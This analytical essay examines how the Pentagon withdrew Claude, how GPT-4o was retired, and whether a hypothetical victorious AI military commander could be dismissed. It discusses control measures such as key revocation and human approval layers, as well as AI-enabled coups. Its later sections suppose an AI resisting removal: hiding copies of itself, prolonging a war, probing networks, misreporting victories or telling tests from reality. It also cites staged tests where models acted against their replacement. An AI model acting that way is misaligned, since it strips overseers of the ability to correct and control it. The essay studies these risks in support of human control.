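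The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who could set limits. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon considered it unworkable to settle individual cases with a private company when it was often unclear what counted as "mass surveillance" or an "autonomous weapon". It later said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Both arguments have some force, since a government can hardly let a supplier veto its operations, and any seller can decline to sell a product for certain purposes.

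The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop the restrictions. It threatened at the same time to ban Claude and to force Anthropic to supply it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private companies to meet its defence needs.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran began, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using its products immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But in the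 same announcement he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon during the changeover, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports.

### Seven months to remove a model

The Pentagon moved its own deadline twice, as Breaking Defense (2026) found by comparing two memos from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies.

| Date of order | Time allowed | Deadline |
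|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 6 months | 27 August |
| 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The memos were almost identical, but in the second Davies left out the statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply chain risk. A federal judge had ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, which may explain the change.

The military kept using Anthropic's products throughout. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the ones forces were using against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after the original order, a defence official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using them.

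Accounts conflict on how much the military was still using Claude in the last months. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Several people told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven and that staff were still using it in the last week of September, including for operations against Iran. Michael had reason to present the change as a success, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors or former officials who may not have known about every part of the system. Maven's main functions might have moved while other users kept Claude, but neither Michael nor the BBC's sources said so. Either way, the military kept using Claude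 for months after the government had declared it a danger.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on it takes far longer. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that models "are not just plug and play" and that removing them can be painful once other systems depend on them. Parameter, a secondary news site, reports that some offices deliberately delayed the change because they expected a settlement, and that military IT staff thought Claude was better than its rivals. Parameter is a weak source for an accusation of disobedience, and the war gave users a simpler reason to keep a tool that worked.

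McClellan gave up his army within minutes of reading Lincoln's order, although Burnside then needed several days to learn the job. The Pentagon had nothing like the army's succession rules for replacing Claude, which many offices and contractors had built into their work. But the six months were partly the government's choice. The President could have ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude immediately and accepted the disruption, so the Pentagon could have switched it off in less than the 220 days that an orderly wartime change took.

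### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In Washington, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges thus treated the war as a reason not to interfere with the ban, while the forces fighting that war were still using the banned product.

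Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". She found that the first law did not support the designation and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She permanently blocked the measures challenged in her court, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Pentagon was still free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier.

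On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority did not require hostile intent because the second law covers risks from "any person", whereas the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The dissenting judge thought the second law also required hostile intent.

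The majority's reasons bear directly on the removal of a commander. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. This law therefore lets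 the government exclude a useful system because it doubts that the system will do as it is told, without proving that anyone meant harm.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while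 Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

Neither court questioned the government's right to stop using a model. Anthropic contested the label and the damage to its other business, and winning the remaining case would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again. The decision to withdraw Claude was legally simple, and the months of delay came from carrying it out.

### A replacement that was also AI

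The Pentagon never planned to stop using such models. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. He offered no measurements, and Parameter's account of users' preferences is the opposite. He was more convincing when he said it was a mistake to have relied on any single model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon could drop any one of them faster in future.

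The military would still depend on AI. Maven stayed in use, so officers kept the platform they knew, although it lost one of its parts. One official told Vincent that he had forbidden his staff to bring him any work they had not run through AI at least once. Rules like this make it harder to manage without AI, even as they make it easier to replace one model with another. The seven months therefore provide little evidence about whether analysts could still have produced targets by hand at anything like the same pace.

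Changing suppliers did not remove the original disagreement either. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound at least as broad as those that led the government to drop Anthropic, though the contracts may define them differently or give the Pentagon more say over how they are interpreted.

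### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Claude's military users had practical reasons to keep it, but many of GPT-4o's defenders simply liked it. When OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from the ChatGPT menu. The company wanted to spare people a confusing choice of models, since GPT-5 would select automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Users protested at once on Reddit and other sites. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warm manner and wrote as if they had lost a friend.

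Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and by 13 August it was back in their menus. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's qualities, and that it had been a mistake to withdraw a model they depended on so suddenly.

OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted. On 29 January 2026, the company announced in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* that it would remove the model on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that it had used the complaints to improve the personality of later models and to let people adjust those models' tone. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its decision.

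The figure of 0.1 per cent understates the attachment to GPT-4o, because only paying customers could select it after August 2025 and most people use whatever model appears by default. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1 per cent could have meant several hundred thousand people. Truman did not reinstate MacArthur, although two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his dismissal. By contrast, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for a small minority of its users because doing so cost it little and refusing might have lost it subscribers. By February most users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI gave the rest two weeks' notice.

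GPT-4o's popularity delayed its removal from ChatGPT by six months. Its users argued for keeping it, so the model did not have to do anything. If soldiers or voters became as attached to a military system, a government could face the same pressure even if the system did not resist removal.

### What neither withdrawal tested

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reported that some models acted against their own replacement in staged tests, but there is no report of Claude or GPT-4o doing so in these two withdrawals.

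Neither model could do much, because neither was directing forces. If the Pentagon had switched Claude off on the first day of the war, analysts would have worked more slowly, but every unit would still have had a human commander and known whose orders to follow. The Claude case cannot show whether officers would ignore a system whose orders they were used to obeying, or whether they could take over its plans in the middle of a battle. It also provides little evidence of how victory affects a removal, since the Pentagon stopped using Claude while the war with Iran was still going on. GPT-4o had devoted users, but they were not relying on it to fight a war.

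## Which conditions for removal would hold for an AI

There is no real case to examine, so suppose a state at war gives an AI system the authority to direct its forces and wins. The public and the army credit the system with the victory, and the cabinet then orders the authority returned to people.

American policy does not allow the appointment of an AI commander. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump defined the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a human four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by October. But military planners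 expect AI to take on more. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the new text, the Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

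Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so the scenario needs to specify the system. Here, the AI plans operations and sends orders to human headquarters, which command 100,000 soldiers. It also flies 50,000 drones directly, with no officer in between. A private company built it, and the state runs it in its own data centres. The enemy surrenders after 18 months.

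### Carrying out the order

The cabinet first has to decide whether to remove the system. Ministers would want to know what harm a change of command might do, but the headquarters that would normally tell them relies on the system for its assessments. If the system forecast that the army would be helpless for a year without it, ministers would struggle to tell whether the forecast was honest or self-serving. Truman, by contrast, could ask Marshall and Bradley about MacArthur without going through MacArthur's staff.

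Technicians then have to cut the system off by cancelling the digital keys it uses to sign orders, so that headquarters and drones reject anything it sends afterwards. This could take minutes, but it fails if the technicians don't know about every key and every copy of the system, or if they think the cabinet has made a mistake and wait for someone to correct it. The company probably could not do the job for them. Under the White House memorandum, for example, agencies must make sure that no supplier can disable a system the troops depend on without the government's approval.

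News of the dismissal also has to reach the forces. A drone out of radio contact cannot check with the capital, as a brigade headquarters can by telephone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may operate where communications are cut off, and may act faster than a commander can intervene. James Johnson imagined such a case in an essay for the European Leadership Network, set during a war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones with failing batteries, out of range of their controllers, autonomously attack an American carrier group. If the cabinet dismissed the system while drones were out of contact, they would keep following their last instructions because the news had not reached them, not to defend their old commander.

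Human officers must next take over operations already in progress. When Burnside replaced McClellan, he had McClellan beside him and directions for the next two or three days. Officers replacing an AI system would inherit thousands of simultaneous movements, along with rules set by the system or earlier ministers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which governments write their "red lines" into drones, which then counterattack too aggressively. An officer who did not know about such a rule could restart the war by moving a patrol.

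Even after its removal, the system has to stay out of command. A misaligned system might have hidden a copy of itself. A more ordinary danger is that officers would keep unofficially asking it for plans and following its advice after the cabinet had legally dismissed it. The public might also demand its return after the first setback, as people demanded McClellan's after Fredericksburg.

### Legal power and expiry

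The legal power to remove is the condition most likely to hold. An AI system has no commission, pension or right to a court-martial, so a government can dismiss it without bringing a charge or wording the dismissal as carefully as Truman did.

Other people's rights could still obstruct removal. The company could sue, as Anthropic did, although the courts left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. A legislature that trusted the system more than the ministers could require its own consent for removal, as Congress did in 1867 to protect the general of the army from President Johnson. It is also unclear who would act if the ministers were unwilling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that Trump placed accountability for military AI inside the chain of command and not with outside regulators. That keeps responsibility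 clear, but if the officers and ministers in the chain had come to depend on the system, no regulator could order its withdrawal.

An expiry date could work better on an AI than on a general. Caesar's soldiers followed him after his authority had arguably lapsed, but engineers can issue an AI keys that stop working on a fixed day. Headquarters and drones would then reject its orders unless somebody renewed the keys, just as Churchill's Parliament would have ended if nobody had extended it.

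But whoever issues the keys can also renew them. Parliament extended its own term five times, and the Pentagon moved its deadline for Claude twice. If the keys were due to expire during a battle, ministers would almost certainly extend them, because the army could otherwise lose its drones and the soldiers they were protecting. To avoid renewals, ministers might make the authority last until the end of the war, but a system that valued its command would then have a reason to prolong the fighting or keep reporting new threats.

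### Who obeys the system

Legal rules matter less than whether the forces take their orders from the office or from the AI system itself. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that separates the two. Commercial models only supply analysis. A separate, state-owned software layer chooses which model does which task, applies the state's rules and holds the results until an authorised person approves an action. It also records every step and allows a return to an earlier version. Dismissing a model would then be like replacing a staff officer, because the orders would still come from the same place.

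Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design. The design also rules out the scenario, because a system that needs a person's approval for every serious action is not in command. It still helps show what the state gave up when it let the system fly the drones directly. Wei and Shu add that having a person in the loop is not enough, because an outside supplier can determine that person's options.

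The soldiers in the scenario would probably accept a new commander more easily than McClellan's did. They have never seen their AI commander, and its orders have always reached them through human officers. But a brigade commander who believes the system kept his men alive may doubt a human general's plan and quietly ask the system for a second opinion.

The drones have no affection for anyone, which could help either the cabinet or the AI system. If they check orders against keys that the cabinet controls, they will accept a new commander immediately. If they take instructions only from the system, nobody can persuade them to abandon it. Persuasion and loyalty to a cause would not have worked on machines as they did on earlier armies. Wallenstein lost most of his army because other generals persuaded its officers to abandon him, and the Union army's loyalty to its cause restrained it when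 Lincoln dismissed McClellan.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would prevent this by giving people at every level of command the ability to "initiate, monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate action". They concede that this may slow a system down but argue that the delay allows better judgement. An army that had just won by being faster than its enemy might not accept the delay. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems until operations are too complex for meaningful oversight. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep human control, which would ease the pressure on both sides to give it up. However, each country would need some way to inspect the other's software, which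 few armies would welcome.

### Whether the system won the war

Truman's case against MacArthur held up partly because Bradley and the other chiefs had the professional authority to contradict the general. To remove an AI, the cabinet would likewise need officers who had followed the AI's decisions closely enough to judge them.

These officers would have better evidence than Bradley had. Historians have to piece together MacArthur's reasons from messages, testimony and memoirs, but engineers can store a system's inputs and outputs. Annett and Giordano recommend a continuous archive of what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators told it. Analysts could also rerun a past battle through the system with one fact changed, which nobody could do with a general. The results would be less reliable if the system was misaligned and could tell a replay from a real battle.

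People willing and able to use the archive may be harder to find. Wood and colleagues review concerns that decision-support systems encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily, and may weaken strategic thinking. Officers who had followed the system for 18 months, and owed it their promotions, would be poor witnesses against it. A second AI could review the record, but if it had learned from similar data, it might miss the same mistakes.

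These witnesses would have to help settle whether the system won the war or was merely present while the army won it. In the earlier example of Kedziora and Stone's rule for judging a general after a battle, one victory raised the ruler's belief that the general was competent from 50 to 62 per cent. A victory by the system might be even weaker evidence. If the state has far more drones than its enemy, attacks might succeed 95 per cent of the time in good conditions and 85 per cent in bad ones. A victory would then raise the ministers' belief that the system was competent only from 50 to 51 per cent.

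A long war offers more evidence. With those odds, a competent system should win about 95 attacks in 100, and an incompetent one, which only guesses at the conditions, about 90. A record of 95 victories and 5 defeats would raise the ministers' belief that the system is competent from 50 to 84 per cent, while 90 victories and 10 defeats would lower it to 11 per cent. The public would see an overwhelming success in either case, so it could give the system almost the same credit for victory whether or not the system had helped.

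This calculation assumes that the ministers know the odds and that each result is independent of the others. In a real war, nobody would know how often the army would have won without the system, and the same weapons, spies and maintenance crews would have contributed to every attack. Ministers could get a better estimate by leaving part of the front to a human staff with similar forces. They would also need independent reports of the results. If the reports came from the system, and it would have reported success whatever happened, even a hundred reported victories would leave the ministers' belief at 50 per cent.

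### What would make the system give up command

McMahon and Slantchev's loyalty threshold depends on five quantities, which need new meanings for an AI:

- θ is how well the system uses forces, compared with the officers defending the government;
- m is the forces that still follow the system after its dismissal, which may be far fewer than it commanded in the war;
- b is how much of what it pursues it can still achieve after giving up command, on a scale where 1 is what it could achieve by ruling;
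- c is what an attempt to keep command costs it, whether or not the attempt succeeds;
- T is the strength of an outside enemy that would defeat the system along with the government.

Like the general, the system is loyal whatever the threat if its chance of beating the government's guards is no greater than b + c. Measured against guards of strength 1, the largest force that a government can safely leave under its control is therefore

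m = (b + c) / [θ(1 − b − c)]

The table gives this limit for some invented values.

| What the system expects | Safe m if θ = 1 | Safe m if θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps half of what it pursues, attempt is costly (b = 0.5, c = 0.1) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Keeps half, attempt costs nothing (b = 0.5, c = 0) | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Keeps nothing, attempt is costly (b = 0, c = 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Keeps nothing, attempt costs nothing (b = 0, c = 0) | 0 | 0 |

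A system ten times as capable is dangerous with a tenth of the forces, so cutting off most of its drones might not be enough. In the bottom row, the system is dangerous if it keeps any forces at all.

The cost c could be much lower for an AI than for a general. A general who plots risks his life, and any officer he approaches may betray him. An AI system might test the network for weaknesses without anyone noticing, and lose nothing it valued if it failed. When c is zero, T no longer affects the decision, so a war would not help keep the commander loyal. The enemy may also fail to restrain the system because, as Paine points out about human armies, some survive a change of regime. An invader who captured the data centres might keep such a useful system running.

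A safe exit raises b, but it is hard to know what to offer an AI. Zhao Kuangyin could promise his generals land, money and marriages, and Zaluzhnyi was made an ambassador. A government could promise to store the system's software instead of deleting it, or to give it other work. Either promise would be easy to keep, but it would help only if the system cared about surviving or being useful. In staged tests some models have acted to avoid being replaced, so such behaviour is possible, but the tests do not show that a promise would have prevented it. If a misaligned system had some other aim, the government would have to let it keep pursuing that aim, which could be the reason for removing it. The system would also have little reason to believe a promise, because the government would not have to keep it once the system had lost its forces.

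The model treats ruling the country as the prize, so it does not apply to a system that values neither rule nor survival. A system that cared only about carrying out lawful instructions would return command however many drones it controlled. But a system with no political ambition could still resist. If its developers had trained it to destroy the enemy's army and it pursued exactly that, it might resist dismissal in the middle of the war, because it could not finish, and give up command willingly after the victory. The general in the model does the opposite, staying loyal while the enemy is strong and rebelling once it is weak. A system that aimed to keep the country secure would never finish its work, so it might resist at any time.

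A government would therefore need to know the system's goals. It could not infer these from the system's victories, since a loyal system and an ambitious one would both try to win.

### Successors and admirers

The White House memorandum tells agencies to obtain models from several suppliers, but that does not prepare people to do the work themselves again. Wei and Shu argue that an army must plan for working with a reduced system when a model is unavailable. They point out that a system that shuts down safely may still leave the army stranded if nothing can replace it.

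In the scenario the human headquarters still exist, and their officers know the units and the ground. They have spent 18 months passing on plans they did not make, but most of them learned to plan before the war, so they could probably recover the skill. After ten years, few of the officers would ever have learned it. Dismissing the AI after the victory would also help the cabinet, because the new staff would have a quiet period in which to learn, whereas their mistakes during the war could have been fatal.

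The new American command may preserve some of this skill. The memo that Vincent obtained set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for giving the services direction on careers in robotics. But someone who can operate drones cannot necessarily plan a campaign.

Soldiers who thought a victorious AI system had saved their lives would defend it, and so would their families, the officers who had risen under it and the company that sold it. Johnson warns that people tend to treat machines as human, to credit the latest military technology with moral virtues and to keep using whatever they have paid for.

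In other ways the system would be a weaker rival than MacArthur. It could not run for office, and if the public credited "AI" in general, the cabinet could switch to another model without much protest. Switching models would not help a cabinet that wanted people back in command, and the first deaths under a human general would give the cabinet's opponents a strong argument for bringing the system back.

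### Easier or harder than dismissing a general

Wei and Shu give the strongest reason to expect that an AI commander would be easier to remove, although they do not compare AI systems with generals. In their design, the commander is a part that the state can replace, with no fortune and no party waiting to nominate it. The cabinet would not need to find a replacement whom the troops liked, as it did with Burnside, because orders would still come from the same office. Ferdinand of Aragon had to travel to Naples to take an army from one man, but a state that held all the keys could disarm an AI commander everywhere at once, before it could react.

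Most of the opposing case comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and Johnson. A general who wants to resist removal needs help from thousands of people, each of whom can refuse. Automation replaces those people, along with the officers who could judge the commander's work or take it over. The government may discover this only when it tries to dismiss the system, because until then everything has gone well. Johnson adds that if armies automate the whole decision-making process, an AI could become an independent actor in war without anyone intending it.

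The two sides disagree more about whether armies will keep safeguards that slow them down than about technology. Each side has some evidence. The Pentagon removed Claude, and its officials insist that people still make the decisions. But during the war with Iran some of Admiral Cooper's staff reportedly relied too much on Maven, and the new doctrine calls for people to monitor actions that AI has begun. In the scenario, the cabinet could probably remove the planning system more easily than a popular general, because human officers stand between the system and the soldiers. The drones would be harder to recover than a general's army unless people had kept control of the drones' keys.

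### A leader with an obedient AI

The cabinet in the scenario wanted to take power away from the system. A head of government might instead use an obedient system to stay in power. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government. It considered AI more likely to give a small group power over everyone else than to fight humanity.

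Suppose that the prime minister who won the war loses the next election and orders the drones to surround parliament. The system need not be misaligned, because it is doing what its user intends. Tom Davidson discusses this danger in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), where he distinguishes a military coup from an executive coup, in which an officeholder removes the limits on his power. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote a report on the subject, worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that insiders could add during development, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

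Leaders have always needed other people's help to seize power. Cromwell could not have cleared the House of Commons without his musketeers, and Mamadou Dia's attempt in Senegal failed because too few soldiers joined him. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders and, if it antagonises them too much, overthrow it or let others do so. Automation weakens both restraints. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while an AI-enabled one might need only a few, such as a company executive who shares unrestricted access to a new system with a handful of trusted researchers.

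*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists other ways to take over an automated army, including hidden backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks. Foreign enemies, employees of the companies that built the army or the country's own leaders could do this. An enemy who takes over the army's software can use the army instead of just bombing it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares the Chilean coup of 1973, which officers secretly prepared against President Salvador Allende, with a takeover that a misaligned AI might coordinate remotely. If the AI were obedient instead, a president with a large automated army that obeyed only him could have put down the officers' revolt, but the same army would also protect a president who had just lost an election. An obedient AI could therefore solve the guardianship dilemma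 for the ruler while making the ruler harder for everyone else to remove.

The 100,000 soldiers in the scenario could still oppose the prime minister, and so could the technicians who run the data centres. Present-day armies depend on far more people than that, so soldiers' refusal is still a check. That check weakens as machines take over the jobs a coup requires, such as guarding buildings, controlling crowds and watching opponents.

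Developers could try to build the soldiers' refusal into an AI. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, instructs Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself requests them. The company compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military, where such a refusal could matter most. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also suggests that a government would resist buying a system that could refuse its orders.

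A system that can refuse orders might also refuse to give up command, so the protection against a dangerous leader could weaken the protection against a dangerous AI. Developers could reduce this conflict by letting the system refuse orders to act, such as an order to surround parliament, but not orders to stop or shut down. A prime minister might then switch it off and install a system that cannot refuse orders to act, but he would need technicians to do it, and they could refuse as soldiers once did.

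A commenter in a discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who used an AI to seize power would be taking a risk himself. He could not easily use people to control the AI while it did so, and a misaligned system might keep the power for itself. The commenter accepts that if the system handed power over, that would be evidence that its alignment was working. The risk might deter a cautious leader, but the prime minister in the scenario has watched the system follow his orders through 18 months of war and may believe he has already tested it.
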